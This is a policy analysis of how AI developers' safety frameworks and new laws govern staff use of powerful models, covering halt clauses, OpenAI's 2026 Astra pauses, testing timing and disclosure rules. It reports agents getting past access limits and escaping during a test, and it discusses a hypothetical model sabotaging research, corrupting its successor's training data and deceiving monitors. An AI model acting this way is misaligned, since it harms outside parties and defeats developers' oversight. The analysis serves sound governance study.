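A developer that uses a powerful model internally has to consider theft by outsiders, misuse by authorised staff and harmful action by the model itself. The table shows how much some common measures help with each.

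| Measure | Theft by outsiders | Misuse by authorised staff | Harm by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Limiting data transfers out of systems that hold weights | Helps | Helps only if an employee tries to steal the model | Helps only if the model tries to copy itself elsewhere |
| Background checks on employees | Helps if a thief needs an accomplice | Helps | No effect |
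| Letting fewer employees use the model | Helps, since there are fewer accounts to break into | Helps | Helps a little, by reducing the work people give the model |
| Requiring a second person to approve critical changes | Helps | Helps against tampering, but not against dangerous questions | Helps if the second person understands the change |
| Logging and monitoring | Helps if it covers access to weights | Helps if it covers what staff ask | Helps if it covers what the model does |

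Weight security works best against outsiders, but it also guards against a model copying itself to computers outside the company. Microsoft expects to need physical limits on the flow of data between devices that hold the weights of Critical models and the outside world. These limits would slow an escaping model as well as a thief, but they would not stop a model from doing damage inside the company's own systems.

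Protecting model weights does less to prevent misuse by authorised staff, because a researcher can ask an internal tool for help with a pathogen without stealing the weights. Encryption cannot stop this, since the system has to decrypt the model to answer anyone. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse with its biological-weapons filters involved contractors who already had permission to use the models, so better protection against theft would not have fixed the problem.

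Deployment safeguards and security measures can both miss an employee who has permission to use a model but uses it for a harmful purpose. G42, for example, designed its deployment safeguards for products used outside the company, on the assumption that nobody had breached its internal security. Its security measures protect against people stealing models or sensitive data. Magic does recognise that staff could misuse models, and says automated detection of misuse "may also apply for internal usage".

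Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are clearer than most frameworks about the limits of weight security. Anthropic says a developer whose model automates research should argue separately that outsiders cannot steal and misuse the model, that malicious insiders cannot get significant help from it, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Security at about RAND Level 4 supports only the argument about outsiders. Anthropic suggests addressing the risks from malicious insiders and the model itself through compartmentalisation, which divides a company's systems so that nobody can reach all of them.

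Limits on employee access can also reduce more than one risk, depending on what they restrict. If Kestrel's developer lets only thirty researchers handle the weights but lets every engineer use the model through an internal tool, it makes theft harder but does little to prevent misuse. If it lets only thirty researchers use the model at all, it reduces both risks. Neither rule limits what Kestrel can do once a researcher has given it a task, so the company also has to restrict the files, credentials and network connections available to the model.

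For every High model, OpenAI's framework requires limits on employees' access according to their jobs, but it lists limits on the model's own credentials and internet access only as examples of safeguards against misalignment. If Kestrel reached High only in AI self-improvement, the framework would require only security controls. OpenAI could then comply by controlling which engineers can reach the training data, even if it gave Kestrel permission to change all of it.

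## When must a developer stop building or using a model internally?

Weight security and access limits let a developer keep working on a dangerous model, whereas a halt clause requires it to stop until stated safeguards exist. Most halt clauses concern training or release, so how much they restrict staff use depends heavily on when the developer discovers the danger. The best test of these clauses so far came in 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

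### What a halt in training leaves running

Suppose a model called Kestrel crosses a threshold in March, a month before its training ends, and its developer has promised to halt development until safeguards are ready. The thirty researchers who expected to start using Kestrel in May have to wait, because the model isn't finished. The promise therefore prevents all internal use, even though it doesn't mention staff.

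If the developer discovers the problem in April, after training has ended, the same promise restricts much less. The developer may not train Kestrel further, but its researchers can start using the finished model in May, and by June Kestrel could be preparing data for its successor. A clause that stops further development of one model does not clearly cover work on the next one, though someone might argue that preparing the data also counts as development. A developer that runs its full tests only after training will usually learn that a model has reached a threshold when a halt has the least effect on staff.

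A developer has to take a finished model away from staff only if its framework includes a rule about using or keeping models. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company could not meet a required standard even with interim measures, it would withdraw the deployed model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the failure concerned security, it would delete the model's weights, which would have ended all internal use whether or not "deploy" covered such use. Anthropic expected to need these steps only rarely.

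### How the halt clauses differ

In version 1.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever it could not apply the safeguards its models' capabilities required. Version 2 tied the pause to security. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay development only in certain competitive situations, chiefly when it has crossed the automated R&D threshold and holds a significant lead over its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasted this retreat with OpenAI's handling of Astra, possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

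Under its beta framework, OpenAI would act on forecasts of a model's risk. In one example, a better prompting technique leads the company to expect a critical cybersecurity rating within six months. Once the chief executive agrees, OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can keep its rating at high or lower. Work to make the model safer could continue during the pause, because the pause could not end without that work. OpenAI called pausing a "last resort" and wanted its Safety Advisory Group to recommend the least disruptive measures that were still safe.

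Version 2 of OpenAI's framework changed the condition for ending a halt. OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model only "until we have specified" suitable safeguards. Taken literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had written down which safeguards were needed, before anyone had built them. The framework separately requires safeguards during development, which mostly prevents this.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to regulating staff use. It allows OpenAI to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the only consequence it states for too high a risk is that OpenAI will not deploy the model. The framework applies to internally deployed models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

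The table compares these clauses with those of six other developers.

| Developer and period | Trigger | What stops | What lifts the halt | Exception for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic lacks | Training or deployment, depending on the missing safeguard | The required safeguards; in version 2, equivalent interim measures | Version 1: an extreme emergency. Version 2: a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
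| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Chiefly, crossing the automated R&D threshold while holding a significant lead | Development and deployment, as needed | Strong enough safeguards, or loss of the lead | Part of the trigger |
| OpenAI, beta | A critical rating before safeguards, reached or forecast | Development that adds capabilities | Safeguards that bring the rating down to high | None in the clause |
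| OpenAI, version 2 | A model reaches Critical | Further development | Specifying safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | A rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards |
| Meta, 2025 | A model uniquely enables a catastrophic attack, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Development | Safeguards that reduce the risk | Implied by "uniquely" |
| Meta, since April 2026 | A model is Critical | Further development without validated safeguards | Validated safeguards | None in the clause |
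| Google, since April 2026 | A model reaches a CCL | Further development without adequate security | Adequate security | Google may accept weaker security that matches rivals' |
| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce | Development and deployment | Safeguards that can deal with the risk | None in the clause |
| Amazon | A model crosses a threshold | Deployment | Appropriate safeguards | None in the clause |
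| xAI, since June 2026 | xAI does not find the risks acceptable | Development, sale or use | A finding that the risks are acceptable | None in the clause |
| Magic | Models pass set coding benchmarks before Magic has tests for dangerous capabilities | Development | Completed tests | None in the clause |

Only xAI lists "use" among the activities it would stop, but it also gives itself the most freedom to decide when. Magic must stop and build the necessary tests if it cannot yet tell whether a model is dangerous, while most of the other developers must act only after finding a danger.

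### Exceptions for rivals' conduct

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" a rival's unsafe release, and announce the change, before it formally relaxes its own safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, however, OpenAI also has it consider the risk that other companies' models already create. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's conduct without a formal adjustment, and OpenAI does not commit to announcing that part of the group's reasoning.

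Version 2 of Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The word "uniquely" in Meta's first framework had a similar effect, because Meta's model would no longer have been Critical once a rival released a model that enabled the same attack.

All these exceptions assume that a halt achieves little if the same danger already exists elsewhere. This is reasonable for misuse, because an attacker who cannot get one company's model can use another's. The argument is much weaker for internal use, because a rival's careless release does not make Kestrel any less likely to corrupt its successor's training data. Anthropic's broader argument, that a careful developer loses influence if it stops alone, still applies to internal use, but it concerns who leads the industry rather than how dangerous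 the model is.

### What did the framework require for Astra?

Both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its AI agents got past limits on what they could access. The table separates what OpenAI did from what version 2 of its Preparedness Framework required.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What version 2 required |
|---|---|---|
| From July 20 | Shut down a service used for training, and later paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | No halt, since OpenAI had not found a Critical model |
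| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused internal work that fell short of new security rules | Arguably stronger safeguards during development; a halt only if doubt counted as reaching Critical |
| August 18 | Described the two-week pause; kept its largest planned run and many Astra workloads on hold | The same |
| August 28 | Restarted the largest run | The same |
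| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | A halt, unless OpenAI had already specified safeguards to a Critical standard |
| September 20 | Stopped one training run, then paused other training, testing and some use of its most capable models | No halt clause tied to incidents |
| October 1 | Resumed training and internal use | Adequate safeguards for Critical models under development |

OpenAI began stopping work before it had doubts about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the shutdown of the training service to July 20, more than two weeks before the announcement about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the July incident and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI specified that the two-week pause had followed the incident.

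The framework became relevant on August 7. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. If it had been equally cautious about Astra, it would have treated the model as Critical from August 7 and halted development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

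OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue if they met the new security rules. It could argue that those rules were the specified safeguards, so the halt ended almost as soon as it began. The framework's wording permits this reading, which is a serious weakness in the clause because a company can prepare its standard in advance, announce that a model is Critical, and continue work the same day.

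On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it classified Astra under version 2. Constantin reports that by August the company no longer thought that version fitted the systems it was building.

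At most, the framework required adequate safeguards during development and a halt of uncertain length. OpenAI chose to go further, pausing training of several models and holding back its largest run until the new requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. In its posts about Astra, OpenAI did not invoke the exception for rivals' conduct.

### Did staff lose access?

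The clearest case of OpenAI withdrawing a model from staff involved a model trained for long tasks, not Astra. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes how OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model, then paused access after observing it fail in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Version 2 contains no halt clause for that situation.

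In August, OpenAI restricted "internal activities" involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. That phrase could include practical work as well as research, but staff whose use met the requirements could apparently continue. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It did not disclose in its August posts how many employees lost access or for how long.

The September pause affected the use of finished models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI as pausing training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, where inference means running a trained model. If Kestrel's developer had announced the same pause in June, engineers would have had to stop letting Kestrel run experiments, though they might still have been able to ask it questions.

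OpenAI also said it would end this pause only after confirming that it had fixed the weakness and then doing more red-teaming. These conditions were stricter than the framework's because OpenAI had to fix something and test the fix, as well as specify a standard. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. The company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

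The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1. The 11 days must run from September 20, when OpenAI stopped the first training run. Condon dates the wider decision to September 25, so staff may have lost access for only about six days.

OpenAI decided for itself that it had met the conditions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word about these fixes, though the review does not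 show that OpenAI resumed too early.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also slowed down in 2026, delaying pretraining, the first main stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports Anthropic's statement about the delay, citing TechCrunch. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incidents.

For Kestrel, such a delay would have moved the start of training from January to mid-February. Staff would have received the model later but kept every model they already had. OpenAI's September pause was much shorter, but it restricted internal use more directly because it interrupted work with existing models.

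The delay was probably voluntary, since Anthropic is unlikely to have held a significant lead while OpenAI was developing Astra. Despite its argument against pausing alone, Anthropic evidently considered a six-week delay acceptable.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed set levels of capability. InfoCom reports that they cited OpenAI's own pause, saying the company had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Common rules would weaken the case for exceptions based on rivals' conduct, but Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce them.

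### Are halt clauses too vague to bind?

The complaint about vagueness dates back to the beta version of OpenAI's framework, which thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but called "very vague". He thought it would work only if the company honoured its spirit. When OpenAI described its pause in August 2026, Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release". tbreak, which quotes her, also reports that thezvi was "very happy to see" the pause but cautioned that the details and follow-through mattered.

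There is good evidence that OpenAI stopped some work. It held back its largest run until August 28, and Astra's release slipped by a few weeks, according to Fortune (2026). A company racing its competitors is unlikely to accept such delays just for publicity. But most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which said the August pause did not halt all research, and outsiders cannot measure how much internal work stopped from a late product release.

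The stoppages also do not show that the halt clause was binding, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again, and much of what it stopped fell outside the clause. The text can be read either way on the central question of whether the clause applied from August 7. The critics are right about the wording, though OpenAI did more than it required.

The framework's threshold helped OpenAI decide when to act, but gave it little guidance on how much internal work to stop. OpenAI had defined Critical cyber capability in advance, and when it could no longer rule that level out, it announced the result and restricted internal work within a day. Without an agreed threshold, managers might have spent weeks arguing about whether Astra's test scores mattered.

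Most halt clauses also depend on the developer measuring its models correctly. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind the July incident. She paraphrases its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company underestimates a model, a capability threshold cannot trigger a halt, though an incident still can, as one did at OpenAI in both July and September.

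OpenAI has since made a broader promise outside the framework. It will respond to an unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently protect. This promise covers incidents as well as test results, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable. A firmer clause could name the event, the uses that must stop and the test for resuming them. Under such a clause, if a model got past its network limits, its developer would have to withdraw the model's tools from every engineer until testers outside the team had checked the repair.

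## Can staff use a new model before it has been assessed?

Under most frameworks, staff can use a new model before it has been assessed. Halt clauses and required safeguards take effect only once the developer knows what a model can do. Most developers promise to assess a model before its release, which may be months after staff start using it. The main exceptions are OpenAI's rule for significant internal agents and Meta's rule for hacking ability, and each covers only some models.

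### What makes a test due

Anthropic's old schedule called for a full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of smaller improvements, even if Anthropic kept the model to itself. But the schedule did not depend on when staff got access to the model.

Suppose Anthropic had built Kestrel and had fully assessed its predecessor in December. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, Kestrel would have about twice its predecessor's effective compute when training ended in April. That is well short of the fourfold increase that would trigger a new full assessment, and the six-month limit would not be reached until June. The thirty researchers could therefore use Kestrel throughout May before a new full assessment was due. The schedule worked better for big jumps, since a model with five times its predecessor's effective compute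 would pass the fourfold mark during training.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for testing an internal model, although Anthropic would normally need test results to determine whether the model is risky enough to belong in a Risk Report.

OpenAI ties testing to deployment, including when it deploys significant agents only to staff. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI also applies its Preparedness Framework earlier. That could bring Kestrel's tests forward to March, but only if OpenAI had forecast the risk.

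The framework is less helpful for small updates. It covers incremental updates and distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. OpenAI can discover such an increase only by testing the model or watching people use it. OpenAI might therefore learn from staff use of an updated Kestrel that it should have tested the model first.

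Google and xAI promise their full evaluations only before external release, while Meta's ratings also cover internal deployment. METR's extracts from Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks do not link the timing of tests to the start of internal use.

### Use while the determination is pending

Test scores alone do not determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results and can ask for "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, when it needs more evidence to make a recommendation. These can take much longer than automated tests. OpenAI does not say outright whether staff may use the model in the meantime, but the order of the steps suggests that a significant agent has to wait.

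While a developer is determining whether a model has crossed the threshold, it can avoid delaying the safeguards by assuming that the model has, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Managers then gain nothing by delaying the decision. However, in its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution" and does not promise to do it every time.

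Meta comes closest to requiring an assessment before staff can use a new model. If a model receives a provisional High rating for hacking, Meta delays its use, including by staff, until harder tests are complete.

Google's rule, by contrast, does not clearly require approval before high-risk internal use of a model that is still being assessed. Kestrel could be running experiments in June while Google's evaluators were still deciding whether it had reached the threshold for stealth.

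| Developer and period | When testing is due | Can staff use the model before the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | After fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training | Yes, at least until one of these limits arrives |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No date for an internal model | Yes |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Before deployment, including deployment of significant internal agents | Apparently not, if the framework covers the model |
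| Google, since April 2026 | Before the first external deployment | Yes |
| Meta, since April 2026 | For each type of deployment, including internal | No, if the first hacking tests point to High |
| xAI, since June 2026 | Before public release | Yes, at least in a small rollout |
| Magic | Before "deploying" frontier coding models | Only if "deploying" means release |

OpenAI's answer would be clearer if its framework included the safety review before internal deployment that it announced in a November post. OpenAI also said in the post that it tests models' "monitorability" during training and before deployment, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is especially useful to know before staff start work with a model, because the company will depend on monitoring from the first day. OpenAI is less firm about who checks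 the result, saying only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations.

### How long can the first public account take?

Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed publicly. It sets no deadline for making that determination, so it could use a model for months before deciding.

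Risk Reports can also disclose the model, but they can be six months apart, and each has a coverage date 30 days before publication. The wait for disclosure is longest when staff start using a model the day after a coverage date. The table shows how this could happen if Anthropic built Kestrel and never released it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Coverage date of a Risk Report |
| May 1 | Staff start using Kestrel |
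| May 30 | Anthropic publishes the report, which does not have to mention Kestrel |
| November 30 | Latest date for the next report |

The public would wait 213 days, one day short of seven months:

30 days + 6 months ≈ 7 months

This calculation assumes that Anthropic uses both periods in full and counts the six months from one publication to the next. It also assumes that Anthropic determines in November that Kestrel is significantly riskier than earlier models. An earlier determination would shorten the wait. If Anthropic made it on June 15, for example, it would have to publish an analysis by July 15, 75 days after staff first used the model. A public release in September would probably also shorten the wait, because Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

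Seven months is not an upper limit, however. If Anthropic never makes the determination, neither rule requires it to say anything about Kestrel while the model stays inside the company. The exception is if Anthropic deploys the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, in which case the next Risk Report has to cover it. It is unclear whether such use also starts the 30-day period, because Anthropic states this minimum only in the rule for Risk Reports.

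So far Anthropic has left roughly six months between reports, though it published its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview in between and can choose to add more recent information to a report. There is no public evidence that it has delayed a determination to avoid publishing, but the rule is weak because it would allow such a delay.

A deadline for the determination would fix most of this. If Anthropic had to decide within 30 days of first giving staff a model, the public would wait at most about 60 days for an account of any model the company judged significantly riskier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report benchmark scores at every major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, a schedule that requires no judgement about risk. The public would learn much less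 from scores than from a risk analysis, but a company could not postpone reporting them by leaving a determination open.

### What companies said about their own timing

Frameworks show what developers have promised, but little about the order in which developers actually test and use their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, asked companies in a summer 2025 survey whether they had completed external safety tests before or after "broad internal deployment".

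Of the two companies that answered, one had finished its external tests only after broad internal deployment. The other chose "partial", meaning it had completed the external tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks before broad internal deployment, but not necessarily its other external tests.

The Institute also asked what testing and safeguards the companies required for broad internal deployment. Its list of safeguards included restricting access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

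| Company | Testing required | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Formal risk management, less strict than for external deployment | Filters against misuse, restricted access to helpful-only models, 30-day logs, analysis of all internal use, and live monitoring |
| xAI | No formal requirements | 30-day logs |
| OpenAI | Pointed to its framework's safeguards for Critical models | Referred to the same answer |

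Zhipu AI reported the most safeguards, but METR's list of frameworks included none from it, so outsiders had no published commitment to compare with its answers. xAI's answer was consistent with its framework, which did not promise a review of internal use until that December.

OpenAI's answer was incomplete. OpenAI said that Critical models would need extra safeguards during development and that it had no such models. It did not mention that its framework also required tests before it deployed significant agents internally, although this requirement most directly answered the question. OpenAI gave the same incomplete answer in the winter survey.

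*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the winter index assessed eight companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (by then called Z.ai) took part in the survey. Three companies told the Future of Life Institute when they had finished external tests. One had finished them before broad internal deployment, one had partially done so, and one had finished them afterwards.

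The answers about required testing were just as varied. One company had no formal requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort for internal and external deployment. On safeguards, two companies selected restricted access to helpful-only models, and one of those also kept 30-day logs. Another wrote that its approach was "nuanced" and depended on the product and the type of harm. None selected live monitoring or analysis of all internal use.

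These answers are weak evidence about what the companies did. The Institute relied on each company's own account, and "broad" could mean a hundred employees or ten thousand. A company that let a small research team use an untested model could still truthfully answer "before". The timing question also covered only external tests, so a company that answered "after" might have done thorough tests of its own first. The answers may also have been out of date by July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Institute found in its next index that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

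Still, a company has little reason to falsely say that its tests came late or that it has no formal requirements, so the unfavourable answers are more credible than the favourable ones. They show that in 2025 at least one company broadly deployed a model internally before external testing had finished.

### Early access or tests first?

A company loses a lot of productivity if its staff wait for a new model to be assessed. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that staff using Claude Mythos Preview became four times as productive on average. Anthropic also said the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which means many employees were using it before there was a finished version to test. Anthropic could have tested earlier versions before staff used them, but further training can change a model's behaviour, so those results might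 not have held for the finished model.

Early use can also improve safety. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff in 2026, used the failures it had observed to improve the tests, the model and the monitoring, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI argues from this experience that no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. The argument is strongest for models that work on their own for hours or days. Kestrel might behave well in every short exercise in April, then lose track of its instructions on a two-day task in June. A developer that relied only on the April tests would release the model in September without knowing about the problem.

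But OpenAI had tested its model before giving it to staff, so its experience is no reason to skip the tests. It shows that a company should also keep looking for problems after testing. OpenAI could respond quickly because the deployment was limited and monitored. If thousands of engineers had been using the model without monitoring, the same failures could have gone unnoticed for longer and done more damage.

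The main argument for testing first is that an untested model can harm people outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that companies routinely try unreleased products on their own staff, usually without risk to third parties. AI models are different because they can reach other organisations' systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a new plane that crashes during a test flight and hits people on the ground.

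The attack on Hugging Face supports Adler's point about bystanders, but it also complicates the case for testing first, because the models broke out during a test. Testing a model means running it, sometimes with its safeguards removed, so testing first protects outsiders only if the company can contain the model during the test.

Early use is also a poor way to detect sabotage. Transformer describes how a model could distort its developer's research by altering a few figures, burying inconvenient results or steering researchers towards unproductive ideas. Researchers would probably notice if Kestrel kept trying to get around its access limits, but they might never notice that it had made one line of research look slightly worse than it was. Even if they did, Kestrel could by then have prepared its successor's training data, and withdrawing Kestrel would not repair that data. Tests can also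 miss a model that hides its aims, but they take place before it has changed anything important.

The danger added by early use depends heavily on the monitoring. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing, which gives a company a reason to cut back when computing power is scarce. Monitoring systems also have flaws. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities.

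Outside assessors plan to draw on both tests and records of staff use. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo can investigate the first two before any employee uses a model, but the third requires records of staff use. A developer that wanted to establish all four would need to test the model and then let some staff use it.

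The evidence therefore favours giving a small group access after a first round of tests, and giving everyone else access only after the formal determination. For Kestrel, that would mean automated tests in April and monitored use by the thirty researchers in May, with no permission to change training data. The company would decide whether the model had crossed a threshold before engineers got access in June. It could still act on a bad result without much disruption, because taking a model away from thirty people is far easier than taking it away from a whole company whose daily work depends on it.

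## What have laws added to the published frameworks?

Since January 1, 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that addresses internal use, which a voluntary framework can leave out. The law lets each developer decide how strict its framework is. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document, separate from their voluntary frameworks, to meet their legal duties.

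### What California requires

The main rules of Senate Bill 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by a developer's own staff does not count.

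The legislature therefore dealt with internal use separately. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, and three of them bear on models that nobody outside the company can use:

- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms"
- reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
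- protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders as well as outsiders.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. Kestrel's developer could write that two managers will discuss the risks before all engineers get access in June, and that would count as describing a review. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so the developer could decide that the thirty researchers' work in May isn't extensive enough to need a review.

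According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires companies to write, implement and comply with their frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since the state would struggle to show that a company had failed to monitor internal use "as appropriate".

A company can also weaken its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so the change can take effect before the public sees it.

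### What the state learns, and when

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If Kestrel's developer assessed that risk in April and sent its summary at the end of June, the state would learn about the model while engineers were using it. The public would have to wait until September, when the developer must publish a transparency report with the release. If the developer never released Kestrel, it would not have to publish a report on the model.

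The legislature chose this secrecy when it amended the bill. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, the amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. They also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Confidentiality may encourage companies to tell the state more than they would tell their competitors, but it prevents outside experts from identifying poor assessments.

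A developer can start using a model internally and then announce it in the three months between two quarterly summaries, so the state may learn of the internal use after the public has learned of the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement.

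Incident reports are faster but cover little. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether internal use was involved. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If Kestrel corrupted its successor's training data in June, its developer would have to decide whether the sabotage met that description.

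### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to those in California's law. The act adds a register of developers but applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

The European Union's rules come from its AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. The table compares the Code with the two state laws.

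| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk from internal use | The framework must describe the developer's approach, including review before extensive internal use | Nearly identical | Signatories assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life |
| Regular reports | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Confidential summaries every three months | A detailed report when a company places a model on the market, with updates after material changes |
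| Incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Serious incidents at any stage, even if the company never releases the model |
| Register of developers | No | Yes, with renewal every two years | Not part of the Code's provisions on internal use |

The European rules less clearly cover a model that stays inside the company. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can meet this condition. The Act treats supplying an AI system "for own use" as putting it into service, and one of its explanatory recitals treats a model inside such a system as on the market. On this reading, the Act would apply if Kestrel's developer connected the model to its code and computing systems in May.

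They acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested. They also conclude that for internal-only systems, regulators mainly receive the company's high-level framework. This is in tension with the rest of their account, because if internal use places a model on the market, its developer should owe the detailed report as well.

The detailed report could reveal a good deal about internal use after a release. The Code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires the report to describe a model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Kestrel's report would have to mention Kestrel's work on its successor's training data, though possibly not until September.

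### The documents written to comply

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identifies Anthropic as the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law, which it did on December 19. Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and other regulations, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The law requires the framework to describe Anthropic's approach to internal use, but the announcement mentions no rule about when staff may use a model.

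In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case about misalignment. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's framework under the law, the law would only have required the company to publish a justification for the change.

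OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of the one it must have under the EU Code. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it treats loss of control as a category of risk, with three tiers. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection, for example by inserting software flaws that survive expert review. This is a better description than OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold of the danger of letting Kestrel write code for its successor. But OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory and does not attach particular safeguards to any of them.

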